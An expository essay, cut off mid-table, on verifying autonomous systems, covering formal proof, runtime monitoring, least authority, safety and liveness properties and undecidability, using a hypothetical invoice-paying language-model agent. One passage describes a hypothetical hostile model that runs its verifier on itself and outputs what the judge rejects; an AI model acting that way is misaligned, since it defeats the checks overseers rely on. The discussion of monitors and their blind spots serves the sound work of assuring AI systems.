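# Verifying autonomous systems: formal proof, monitoring and bounded trust

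## What it means to verify a system that decides for itself

In engineering, verification means showing that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For example, a lift must never move with its doors open, and a bank transfer must take from one account exactly what it adds to another. Engineers have verification methods that work well on lifts and bank transfers. It is disputed whether the same methods work on a robot, a self-driving vehicle or a software agent that picks its own next step, partly because nobody wrote those steps down beforehand.

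Validation checks that the specification is the right one. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, while validation shows that it serves its intended purpose in its intended environment. A system can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose a company's payment software must get a manager's approval for any payment above £500, and a supplier bills a £900 job as two invoices of £450. Software that pays both without asking anyone meets the requirement as written but defeats its purpose, which was to have a person look at large bills. Verification would not catch this problem because it takes the specification as given.

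### Four ways of gaining confidence

A formal proof is a machine-checkable argument that a model of a system meets its specification in every case the model covers. In theorem proving, people construct the argument much as mathematicians do, usually with software that checks each step. In model checking, a program automatically works through every state that a finite model can reach and looks for a run that breaks the specification. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) describes the number of states as a well-known weakness of model checking. If each of twenty invoices can be new, awaiting approval, approved or paid, there are 4²⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. Practitioners have ways to reduce such numbers, but they need a model first, and a proof about the model applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate.

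Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. In his 1972 ACM Turing Lecture, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that tests are good at revealing bugs but "hopelessly inadequate" for proving that a program has none. He knew of an exception, which the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes. If a function accepts only finitely many inputs, a tester can try them all, and the tests then amount to a proof. Robots in streets and agents that read email face far too many possible inputs for this. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018) judged that testing and simulation alone are not enough to ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly, or to support their certification.

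Runtime monitoring moves the check to the moment of use. A runtime monitor is a program that reads the record of a system's behaviour as it unfolds and reports whether the system is keeping a rule. Leucker and Schallhart explain the difference from model checking in terms of sets. A model checker has to establish that all the runs of a model lie inside the set of correct runs; a monitor only has to establish whether this one run does. That is usually a cheaper computation, and it needs no model of the system at all. The price, as the textbook chapter *Introduction to Runtime Verification* notes, is limited coverage, since a monitor gives no verdict on runs that have not happened. (Some rules also defeat a monitor even on the run in front of it.)

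The remaining approach is to limit what the system may do. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) lists least authority and isolation among its controls on the side effects of agents inside a company. Least authority means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. If an agent can draw on only one account, which holds £2,000 and has no overdraft, it cannot lose more than £2,000 from that account unless somebody adds money. We can know this without understanding how the agent reasons, provided we are right about how the bank's software works.

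### Autonomy, opacity and openness

Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses its own actions without a person fixing or approving each one. It comes in degrees, and *Assured Autonomy Survey* (Rouff and Watkins, 2022) found no clear agreement among researchers or practitioners on where an automated system becomes an autonomous one. The survey reproduces Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale from 1978. At level 5, the system selects an action and carries it out if the operator approves. At level 7, it does the whole job and reports afterwards, and Rouff and Watkins suggest that such a system could already be called autonomous. At level 10, it also decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

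A system's capability is separate from its autonomy. A company can take the most capable model on the market and let it only draft payments for a clerk to send. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, and shows how a developer can change how much the user takes part while keeping the same model and request. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) argues that capability benchmarks are therefore not enough, and that evaluators should also measure how much involvement an agent requests from its user.

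Two other difficulties are often called autonomy. One is opacity, meaning that people cannot work out what the system will do from its decision procedure. Leucker and Schallhart considered a mild form of this in 2008, library code that comes without its source. A neural network is a stranger case, because its owner can read every number in it and still have no usable description of how it will treat a given invoice.

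The other is openness, meaning that nobody has a precise description of what the system may encounter in its environment. Leucker and Schallhart observe that a correctness proof may then require assumptions about how the environment behaves, and they recommend checking those assumptions while the system runs.

Autonomy, opacity and an open environment do not always occur together. A chess program that uses a neural network is free to choose its moves and is opaque, but the rules of chess describe its environment completely. A garden sprinkler that switches on when the soil is dry has almost no freedom and a decision rule anyone can read, but it operates outdoors, where it is exposed to dogs, frost and burst pipes. A credit-scoring network that only advises a loan officer is opaque but has hardly any autonomy.

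Even the standard scale for vehicles mixes a system's freedom to choose with the range of surroundings it can handle. On the six-level scale from the engineering body SAE International, which Rouff and Watkins also describe, a level 4 car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as good weather or well-marked highways, and a level 5 car does all the driving under all conditions. The step from level 4 to level 5 widens the range of surroundings but adds little freedom to choose.

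Distinguishing autonomy from opacity and openness matters because each has a different remedy. Requiring approval for a system's actions reduces its autonomy but doesn't make its decisions less opaque. A car on a fenced test track is as autonomous as before, though its environment is less open. An argument that autonomy makes a system unprovable can be tested by checking whether it would still hold if the same system had a readable decision rule or a closed environment.

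### An agent that pays invoices

Take a software agent that handles a company's bills. A language model reads incoming email, compares each invoice with the purchase orders and delivery notes on file, and has two tools: one asks a manager for approval, the other instructs the bank to pay. The agent has some autonomy, since it decides what to pay and when. It is opaque, since a neural network makes those decisions. And its environment is open, since anybody with the address can send it an invoice. The company gives it four rules:

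- R1: never pay over £500 without recorded approval.
- R2: never pay the same invoice twice.
- R3: pay every valid invoice eventually, where "valid" means that the invoice matches a purchase order and a delivery note on file.
- R4: pay only what the company truly owes.

R1 also sets the agent's level of autonomy, which depends on the size of the payment. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the agent works at level 5 for payments above £500 and at level 7 for payments below that, assuming it reports them.

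### Traces, safety and liveness

A trace is the recorded sequence of a system's actions and observations in one run. A short one for the invoice agent might go like this:

1. Invoice 118 arrives, for £640, and matches the files.
2. The agent asks for approval.
3. The manager approves, and the approval goes on record.
4. The agent pays invoice 118.
5. Invoice 119 arrives, for £90, and matches the files.
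6. The agent pays invoice 118 again.

Step 6 violates R2, and no later event can undo the violation. Even if the supplier returns the money, the trace still contains two payments of one invoice. R2 is a safety property, which is a rule that something bad never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite moment. R1 is also a safety property, because a payment of £640 with no approval on record violates it as soon as the payment is made.

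Invoice 119 is still unpaid when the trace stops, but this does not violate R3, because R3 sets no deadline and the agent may still pay. R3 is a liveness property, a rule that something good eventually happens, so no finite record can show a violation. If the company rewrote R3 to require payment within thirty days, it would become a safety property, because a record of those thirty days would show any violation.

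The exact definitions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, who built on an informal distinction that Leslie Lamport had drawn in 1977. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states; a program that halts simply repeats its last state for ever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. Write σᵢ for the first i states of an execution σ. Then P is a safety property if, for every execution σ,

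σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i ≥ 0 such that, for every infinite continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

In words, any execution that breaks the rule has a finite opening stretch after which it is beyond rescue. P is a liveness property if

for every finite sequence α there is an infinite continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

Here, any finite beginning of a run can still be continued so that the property holds. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples, "guaranteed service", requires that every request is eventually satisfied, and R3 is the same property applied to invoices.

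They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the two kinds together cover any rule that one can write as a set of executions. A company needs both kinds. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties. An invoice agent that never pays anybody satisfies R1 and R2 and fails only R3.

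Safety and liveness properties also need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. For R2, the invariant might be that the software has sent money at most once for each invoice it has marked as paid, and never for an unmarked one. A liveness proof uses a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall for ever, such as the number of invoices ahead of a given invoice in the queue. Any proof of R3 must also assume something about the manager, because if the manager never answers, the agent cannot pay invoice 118 without breaking R1.

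### The rule about the world

R4 is a safety property if each state includes what suppliers delivered and what people agreed, but nobody has sequences that complete. The agent's trace alone cannot establish whether it kept R4. Suppose agents at two companies produce the same trace: an invoice for £300 of printer toner, a matching purchase order, a signed delivery note and a payment. At one company the toner arrived, but at the other a dishonest clerk signed for boxes that never came. The first agent has kept R4 and the second has broken it, even though their traces are identical.

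In *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Fettke and Reisig (2026) distinguish what happens in the world, what observers record, and what a formal model allows. They sort processes into seven groups by which of the three contain them. The missing toner belongs to the group of processes that appear in the records and fit the model but never took place. Their worked example is a shop's refund department where, for example, no employee may decide their own claim. They conclude that an observer can detect any violation there, but they also assume that observers see every unintended process. That assumption is reasonable for R1 and R2, but the difficulty with R4 is that observers may not see every unintended process.

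*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which concerns commitments by AI agents, uses two conditions to link an agent's record to the world. Fidelity requires the record to remain a valid description of the world as the agent works. Adequacy requires the intended safety property to hold in any world described by a record that follows the rules. In the paper's example of a trading agent, a recorded price is a valid description if the service reported that price at that time, even if the price has since changed. The delivery note is also faithful if it is read as a record that somebody signed for toner. Fidelity holds at both companies, but adequacy does not.

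The other rules also depend on the world, but less. R2 concerns payments, and a trace reveals a double payment only if both payments appear in it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own monitoring framework, whose assurance does not cover actions that bypass the monitored interface or changes in the world that the software cannot observe.

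### Two questions in dispute

Leucker and Schallhart wrote in 2008 that when software services act as autonomous agents under contracts, analysis before execution becomes "next to impossible" because so much depends on the agents involved. Fettke and Reisig reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that even when software is verified, a person's mistake or a faulty device can produce an incorrect process, so outsiders need grounds for trust throughout a system's operation. Much of their argument concerns openness and would also apply to a refund department that uses no AI.

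Both positions raise the same two questions. Does autonomy itself reduce what people can prove about a system before it runs? Where proof falls short, can observing the system make up for it?

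## The argument that more autonomy leaves less to prove

The argument that autonomy itself reduces what people can prove has four premises:

1. A proof needs a specification, and open-ended goals resist one.
2. A proof needs an environment model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, and autonomous systems meet situations that nobody modelled.
3. A proof needs a decision procedure that people can analyse, and procedures learned from data resist analysis.
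4. Greater autonomy makes all three problems worse.

If all four are true, then the more a system decides for itself, the less its makers can prove about it before it runs.

Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, hold all four. They are not hostile to formal proof, since Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for developing model checking. They argue that established engineering methods assume clear requirements from the start, that self-driving cars and smart grids work in unpredictable surroundings, and that nobody can mathematically verify machine-learned components. They conclude that formal verification of the global properties of autonomous systems "is not feasible", which leaves simulation and testing as the only realistic way to assess a whole system.

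### Goals without specifications

A company can tell an agent to keep its suppliers happy, but nobody can write down exactly which sequences of actions would count. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) considers this a basic difference between agents and ordinary programs. Programs handle values and messages, while an agent handles a desired future state, which people often describe incompletely and in everyday language.

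Written rules can be almost as hard to formalise. The Rules of the Air, which pilots in the UK must follow, are about 15,000 words long, and some passages can be read in several ways. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) judges that formalising all the rules would not be practical.

But a proof can use part of a specification. The invoice agent's overall goal is vague, and R4 (pay only what the company truly owes) is hard to define, but R1 (make no payment over £500 without recorded approval) and R2 (never pay the same invoice twice) are precise. People can therefore prove that an agent obeys a particular prohibition even when its overall goal is too vague for a proof.

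The difficulty of specification also has little to do with autonomy. Software that summarises a contract when a user presses a button chooses no actions, yet it is no easier to specify what makes a summary good than what makes a supplier happy.

### Situations that nobody modelled

Automated planning, in which software works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, is decades old. Foster's example is the Remote Agent, which made plans aboard a spacecraft 25 years ago. Its engineers first gave it a formal description of the possible states and what each action would do. An agent built on a language model often has no such description. It has to find out as it goes what a tool does, which observations matter and whether it can undo an action.

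This is an obstacle to proving what will happen in the world, but some proofs do not require predicting the system's surroundings. A proof that payment software never pays the same invoice twice can hold for any emails, from anyone, in any order. It needs an exact description of what reaches the software, such as an invoice number and an amount, but does not depend on who sends invoices or why. The conclusion is narrower as a result. If a supplier sends one bill twice under two invoice numbers, the software may pay both, and the proof will still be correct because it only rules out paying the same invoice number twice.

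So an open environment limits which rules people can prove a system will follow. They can often still prove rules about the system's own actions, but proving rules about the effects of those actions requires assumptions about the world.

### Decisions that nobody can read

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes classical formal methods as difficult to apply directly to large language models, because the models are stochastic (the same input can produce different outputs) and work in natural language. A proof that the invoice agent will always recognise a forged delivery note would have to reason about billions of numbers, none of which represents a delivery note.

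However, a neural network with no autonomy can be just as hard to analyse. Consider a classifier that looks at a scanned invoice and outputs "genuine" or "forged" for a clerk to read. It has no tools or goals, and it never decides when to act. If each scan is a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰¹⁰. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note that such a network always finishes its calculation, so every input could in principle be checked, but they call this intractable. Checking the outputs would also require a definition of "forged".

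The classifier therefore has both the specification problem and the opacity problem, even though it has no autonomy. If the company replaced it with twenty readable rules, the opacity would go away but the level of autonomy would not change.

### Does autonomy make it worse?

Foster offers the most careful defence of the fourth premise. He arranges systems along a continuum that starts with a fixed procedure, moves to a policy (a mapping from situations to actions) with adjustable settings, then to a planner, and ends with an open-ended generator of policies. At each step, more of the system's behaviour is determined at runtime rather than at design time. Engineers can inspect a fixed policy before deployment, but the policy an open-ended generator will produce doesn't exist yet, so they have to verify the generator.

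But the generator exists before deployment. As Foster acknowledges, a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data, such as a language model) is a fixed function while it is in use. If people could read that function, they could ask which policies it might generate, just as they ask which moves a chess program might make. The main obstacle is again the model's opacity.

Sifakis and Harel define autonomy as the ability to achieve goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment, so on their account a system in fixed surroundings hardly counts as autonomous. That definition is reasonable for a self-driving car, but it makes part of the fourth premise true by definition. In *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2022) draw the milder conclusion that pre-coded, adaptive and fully autonomous systems may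 need different verification techniques, and that no single technique will work for everything.

There is also an argument from sheer numbers. Suppose the invoice agent had 20 tools instead of two and could call any of them at each of 50 steps. The number of possible action sequences would be

20⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁶⁵,

without even counting the different amounts and suppliers it could enter. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need more than 10⁴⁸ years.

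The number is correct, but it matters only if someone tries to check the sequences one at a time. Take R2 again, and suppose that only one of the 20 tools can send money. The tool keeps a list of paid invoices, refuses any invoice already on it, and adds each new invoice in the same indivisible step as paying it. The invariant (the condition that every step must preserve) is that each invoice on the list has had exactly one payment and every other invoice has had none.

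When the agent starts, the list is empty and nobody has received any money, so the invariant holds. Nineteen of the tools can neither send money nor alter the list, so they preserve it. The payment tool either refuses, which changes nothing, or pays an unlisted invoice and lists it, which takes that invoice from no payments to one. The invariant therefore holds after every step, whether the agent takes 50 steps or 50 million. Twenty short checks have covered all 10⁶⁵ sequences. (They concern the tools and not the agent's reasoning, and they cover the agent only because it has no other way to pay.)

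Symbolic model checkers automate a similar saving by using formulas to describe whole sets of states instead of storing each state separately. For example, "the balance is at least zero" describes infinitely many balances, and the checker can use this formula to work out where a tool call leads from all of them at once. The method can fail if the formulas grow too large to handle, and finding a good invariant may take a person weeks. But the difficulty depends on how much structure the system has, and a system with 10⁶⁵ possible runs may have a lot of it.

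### Model-checking what an agent decides

Autonomy does not in itself prevent people from proving interesting things about a system. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) describe how they proved what the software of a pilotless aircraft decides, leaving aside what happens as a result.

Their method starts with the system's design. The aircraft has an autopilot above its hardware to handle continuous matters such as holding a course. Above the autopilot is a separate decision-maker, which they call a rational agent because it has explicit reasons for its choices. The agent rarely receives exact sensor values. Other software usually gives it a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a value has passed a threshold. The agent therefore chooses within a discrete set of situations, even though the physical possibilities may be infinite.

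They write the agent in a belief-desire-intention language called Gwendolen. Beliefs are the agent's stored information, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. A programmer supplies plans that connect the three. For the invoice agent, one plan might be to ask for approval if the goal is to settle an invoice, the agent believes that the amount is over £500, and it does not believe that a manager has approved. The plan is easy to read, and it is also the code that runs.

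The checking tool is Agent Java PathFinder, or AJPF, which extends a model checker for programs in the language Java. It explores every execution of the agent's program and compares each one with a rule. If an execution breaks the rule, AJPF returns it as a counterexample. The rules use temporal logic, in which □ means "always" and ◊ means "eventually", with extra symbols such as B for "the agent believes" and I for "the agent intends". One requirement that Fisher and his co-authors give is

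B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ.

In words, if the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ.

AJPF also needs inputs for the agent, which the researchers supply without having to predict the world. They work out from the program which perceptions it can react to, then let every combination of those perceptions occur. In a later paper, also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives the example of a robot with two plans: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is a path. The two beliefs make four combinations. If the programmer has given the path plan priority by mistake, the robot drives on when it detects both an obstacle and a path, and the checker finds that case. Dennis describes priorities that go wrong when several things happen together as typical of the errors this approach detects.

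For the uncrewed aircraft, the team chose three of the Rules of the Air. When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right. An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless someone tells it otherwise. And no aircraft may taxi without permission. The first of these became

□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right)),

meaning that whenever the agent believes that an object is approaching head-on, it believes that its own direction is to the right. The researchers built a simulated environment with a sensor unit, a navigation manager and an air traffic controller, and AJPF verified all three rules.

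Fisher and his co-authors report that this kind of verification can also reveal inconsistencies in the Rules of the Air themselves. For example, an aircraft turning near an aerodrome without special instructions might meet another aircraft head-on. One rule requires it to turn right to avoid a collision, while the aerodrome rule forbids turning right. Their formula for the aerodrome rule covers only turns that the agent makes as part of navigation, so an emergency turn need not break it. A human reader might make that exception without noticing, but someone had to write it into the formula.

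A failed proof can be useful too. In another of their cases, a satellite has to return to its path after a leaking fuel line pushes it off. The researchers tried to prove that it would always get back eventually. They couldn't, and found that if a request to move elsewhere arrived at the wrong time, the agent could try to go to two places at once.

The method is still in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends belief-desire-intention agents partly because AJPF checks the agent's actual program before it runs, without reducing the agent's performance.

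### What the aircraft proof leaves out

The aircraft's agent might believe that it has permission to taxi because it misheard the radio. If it then taxis, it breaks the aviation authority's rule while still complying with the rule that AJPF verified. Fisher and his co-authors acknowledge this. They distinguish between whether a system chooses correctly given its beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are, and AJPF verifies only the first. They defend this distinction by arguing that we generally regard a person as acting safely if they used all the information they had and competently chose the safest option.

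The comparison is partly right, but passengers also care whether the pilot can see. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes checking an aircraft's agent against the Rules of the Air as "necessary, though not sufficient" for broader confidence. The three rules checked are also a very small part of the 15,000-word Rules of the Air. The 2013 work does not cover probability or consider learning and planning in any detail.

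Letting the environment do anything also makes verification slow. Dennis reports on a cruise-control agent with four possible perceptions: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. That gives 16 combinations each time the car acts. Checking one property this way took 4,906 states and just over 32 minutes. When the researchers assumed that the driver never pressed both pedals at once and accelerated only when it was safe, the check took 1,677 states and about eight minutes. They then altered the program so that it was correct only if the assumptions held, and ran it in a simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time. A monitor reported that the assumption had failed. Half an hour for four yes-or-no perceptions suggests that this tool would be impractical for an agent that reads email, though other methods can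 handle much larger sets of states.

Vehicle convoys show how researchers work around some of these limits. In a convoy, a person drives the lead vehicle and the others follow autonomously. AJPF cannot handle timing and is too demanding to check the whole system, so *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) divides the work. AJPF checks each agent's decisions against a simplified version of the other vehicles, and a second model checker, Uppaal, checks timing with a simplified version of the agents. (Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, later added reasoning about the space each vehicle needs.)

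AJPF established that a vehicle never starts to join the convoy unless it believes the leader has confirmed. Uppaal established that by the time a vehicle receives the leader's agreement, the vehicle behind the gap has widened the space in front of it. Dennis combines the two to conclude that no vehicle starts to join before there is room. That conclusion assumes that a vehicle believes it has the leader's agreement only when it has received it. If a faulty radio led a vehicle to believe this wrongly, it could start to join before there was room, even though both proofs were correct.

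Even so, Sifakis and Harel use convoys as an example of the most complex architecture on their scale, and this proof is about the decisions, messages and spacing in a convoy. Useful proofs about highly autonomous systems are possible when the decision procedure is readable.

Foster could reply that these agents sit near the fixed end of his continuum, because programmers wrote every plan in advance. He would be right, so the aircraft case does not settle what anyone can prove about an agent that invents its plans. But someone can still check an invented plan before the agent carries it out. In the *Soteria* (2026) framework, a language model writes a plan in a restricted form, with explicit steps and conditions, and theorem provers check it against a formal policy before the agent calls any tool. Soteria's developers did not have to understand the model that wrote the plans. In the evaluation,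 the framework produced no violations of the specification with any of the models, and the agents completed 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points more tasks than with the best alternative. The guarantee depends on people having formalised the policy correctly and on the tools behaving as described, and the provers may fail to finish.

### Rice's theorem

Some writers think mathematics has already ruled out proof. They most often cite Rice's theorem, from 1953, which Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states for AI safety in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Every possible program is given a number x, and φₓ is the function that program x computes, which may be undefined for some inputs because the program may run forever on them. Let P be a set of such functions, for example the safe ones, that contains at least one of them but not all. Then no algorithm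 can decide, for every x, whether φₓ belongs to P.

The theorem concerns only what programs do, so a question about a program's text or structure, such as whether it has at most 100 states, can still be decidable.

The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever halt. Suppose somebody sells a verifier that takes any program and correctly answers whether it could ever pay an invoice twice. Pick any program M and any input i, and write a new program N that does the following:

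1. Run M on i without paying anything.
2. If M halts, pay invoice 118 twice.

N breaks R2 exactly when M halts on i. The verifier's answer about N would therefore show whether M halts on i, for any M and i. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so the seller's claim is false.

The general case works the same way. Let e be the function that is undefined everywhere, which a program computes if it runs forever on every input. Assume that e is outside P (if it is inside, exchange P for its complement). Choose a function f in P, and let N first run M on i and then compute f on whatever input N received. If M halts on i, N computes f, which is in P. If M never halts, N computes e, which is not in P. A procedure for deciding whether a program computes a function in P would therefore also decide whether M halts on i.

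The theorem rules out a single verifier that always gives a correct yes or no for every program. A verifier can still return "don't know" for some programs, or accept only programs in a restricted language. Someone can also prove R2 for a particular program, as with the payment tool and its list, and the proof is even easier for a program with no instruction for sending money.

The theorem applies to payroll software and video games as much as to AI agents, because none of its conditions involve autonomy. It has been true for as long as people have been proving things about programs. If it ruled out verifying autonomous systems, it would also rule out verifying all other software.

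Melo and colleagues use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They call a model aligned if a fixed judge program would approve all its outputs. In their intuitive version of the argument, a hostile model contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on its own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model produces an output that the judge rejects. The result applies to arbitrary models, so some models can still be proved aligned. Developers can build an unlimited number of them by starting with components they have proved aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve the property.

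They do give one reason why agents might be harder to verify than other software. A single pass through a neural network always finishes, but an agent runs the network in a loop that may never end. They propose guaranteeing that the agent halts, for instance with a counter that stops it after a fixed number of steps. This makes the question decidable in principle but not necessarily in practice. They suggest keeping the number of steps a check would take to something like 2⁸⁰, but the invoice agent, with 20 tools and a limit of 50 steps, already has about 2²¹⁶ possible sequences of tool calls.

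However, a program doesn't have to halt for engineers to prove something about it. Traffic-light software should run for years, and engineers can still prove that it never shows green in both directions, because proving an invariant doesn't require the program to stop. Engineers can't check every run to its end if the program loops forever, but they can rarely do that even for programs that halt.

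Gumbau Mezquita argues for a stronger conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He grants that someone might verify one fixed system at one moment, but he is concerned that a general system would rewrite itself. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether it will remain safe after its next rewrite. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of remaining safe, so it has the same limit as that theorem. It rules out a universal predictor but not a particular system that refuses any new version without a checked proof. He replies that all such arrangements involve giving something up, such as some freedom in how the system may change. That seems right, and many developers would accept that loss.

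Sifakis and Harel also base their conclusion of "not feasible" partly on a result of this kind. They cite undecidability in systems with an arbitrary number of components, even when each one is simple. This rules out a method that works for all such systems, but it may still be possible to prove a given convoy protocol correct.

### The result from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan's *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (April 2026) offered a different argument, based on how much information a case contains. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program that prints them will be much shorter than one that lists them all.

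Hasan encodes one interaction as a string x that contains an input, the system's output and a policy. P(x) is true if the output satisfies the policy on that input. His verifier is a formal theory T that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list one by one. The theorem is that, once n is large enough, T cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) ∧ K(x) > n,

that is, "x complies with the policy, and x has complexity greater than n".

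If T could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n, a program could list T's proofs until it found one for a chosen n, and then print the x in question. The program has a fixed length apart from n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program needs about 10,020 bits. Yet it prints x, and T proves that no program shorter than a million bits can print x. T proves only true statements, so this is a contradiction. Gregory Chaitin used the same idea in 1974 to show that formal theories cannot prove high complexity in general.

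The theorem doesn't support Hasan's corollary that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases whose complexity exceeds a given bound. T can't prove compliance and high complexity together, but only because it can't prove the high complexity. Suppose the policy forbids payments over £500, and the invoice agent receives an email containing a million random characters and pays £90. The case has enormous complexity, but proving that it complies takes one comparison, between 90 and 500. T just can't prove that the email is as random as it looks. More generally, if a program can check a policy on a finished case, any theory with basic arithmetic can prove each true P(x) by writing out the steps of the check.

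Hasan's theorem rules out a theory that certifies how complex its compliant cases are, but it does not affect proofs about individual outputs or particular systems. Hasan himself recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each case, which makes sense only if such proofs exist. Like Rice's theorem, his theorem would apply equally to a system with no autonomy.

### Changing what counts as correct

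Another response is to keep proof but change what people try to prove. Foster proposes that computer scientists move from functional correctness, which means that a program gives the right output for each input, to behavioural correctness, which concerns what an agent does over time relative to its goals and constraints. He calls the change an "extension rather than a replacement" and notes that temporal logic has covered non-terminating systems for decades. In his view, the new development is that agents make such systems the normal case.

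He suggests several criteria besides the familiar safety and liveness properties. A safety envelope is a set of acceptable states, S_safe, and an agent satisfies it if every state it could reach, under any policy it might generate, is in S_safe. Regret is V* − V^π, where V* is the value the best possible policy would achieve with full information and V^π is the value the agent's policy achieves. If perfectly timed payments would have earned the company £1,000 in early-payment discounts and the agent earned £800, its regret is £200. A satisficing criterion sets a standard that is good enough given the agent's resources, such as £700 in discounts.

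These definitions help with vague goals, because a company can state an envelope or a threshold without defining ideal behaviour. They also allow for reasonable mistakes, as Fisher and his co-authors do when they judge an agent by its beliefs. But they don't make an opaque agent easier to analyse. Proving a bound on regret requires knowing how well the agent chooses, and Foster regards bounds for agents in open environments as an unsolved problem. He also thinks a safety envelope may be intractable to prove directly for an open-ended agent, and prefers to put the important limits in a smaller mechanism outside the agent.

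Sifakis and Harel suggest a compatible approach they call relative verification, in which engineers prove that the conventional parts of a system are correct on the assumption that the machine-learned parts are. This requires a definition of correctness for the learned parts, which Sifakis and Harel expect to be probabilistic.

### The claim that survives

One version of the original claim is true almost as a matter of logic. Suppose system B can do everything system A can do and more. Any rule that holds in all of B's possible runs also holds in all of A's, but A may always follow some rules that B can break. More freedom can therefore shorten the list of rules a system is certain to follow, but never lengthen it.

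How much less can be proved depends on what the agent is newly allowed to do. The company can give the invoice agent nineteen more tools that only read files, and R2 will be as provable as before. But the earlier proof of R2 fails if the agent gets a second way to send money that bypasses the list of paid invoices.

The loss matters more when the agent is opaque. With a belief-desire-intention agent, a proof can use the agent's plans to exclude actions that it is able to take but never would. Nobody can yet exclude much this way with a language model, so a proof has to treat every permitted action as one the agent might choose. A proof can still establish R1 and R2 if the payment software enforces them. It cannot establish R3, which requires the agent to pay every valid invoice eventually, because the agent is free to do nothing.

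Autonomy alone doesn't stop people from proving things about a system. But if they can't analyse how it decides, they can prove only claims that hold no matter what it decides, and each new power they give it may reduce what they can prove.

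## What a formal proof of software guarantees

If payment software is to enforce R1 (no payment over £500 without recorded approval) and R2 (never pay the same invoice twice) whatever the invoice agent decides, the company has to know exactly what a proof about that software would establish. A correctness guarantee is the conclusion of a formal proof, together with the assumptions on which it holds. It has the form

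A ⇒ for every x ∈ C, M(x) satisfies S,

where A stands for the assumptions, C for the cases that the proof covers, M for a mathematical model of the software and S for the specification. In words, if the assumptions hold, the model meets the specification in every covered case.

The earlier proof of R2 shows why A matters. It assumed that the payment tool pays an invoice and adds it to the list of paid invoices in one indivisible step. But the bank's computer makes the transfer and the company's computer keeps the list, so a real program has to do one before the other. If it sends the money first and crashes before updating the list, it may pay again when it restarts. If it updates the list first and crashes before sending the money, it never pays twice, but the supplier gets nothing, which breaks R3 (pay every valid invoice eventually). Another design attaches the invoice number to every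 transfer and relies on the bank to refuse a repeat. Programmers can prove R2 for that design too, but A then includes a claim about the bank.

The proof guarantees that the company won't pay twice only if the bank refuses repeat payments. If the bank accepts them, the proof is still valid, but the company can pay twice.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it says. For the payment software, it includes at least these parts:

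| Part | What has to be right | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The formal rule expresses what the company wants | The rule requires approval of an invoice but not of an amount, so approval of a £640 bill also covers a payment of £6,400 |
| Model of the surroundings | The database, operating system and bank behave as described | A power cut wipes the latest entries from the list of paid invoices |
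| Compiler | The running program does the same as the source code | The compiler removes a check that it wrongly treats as redundant |
| Hardware model | The processor and memory behave as described | One flipped bit in memory turns £90 into £8,282 |
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | A bug makes it accept a proof of something false |
| Deployment | The company runs the program that the proof describes | Somebody installs an update and does not redo the proof |

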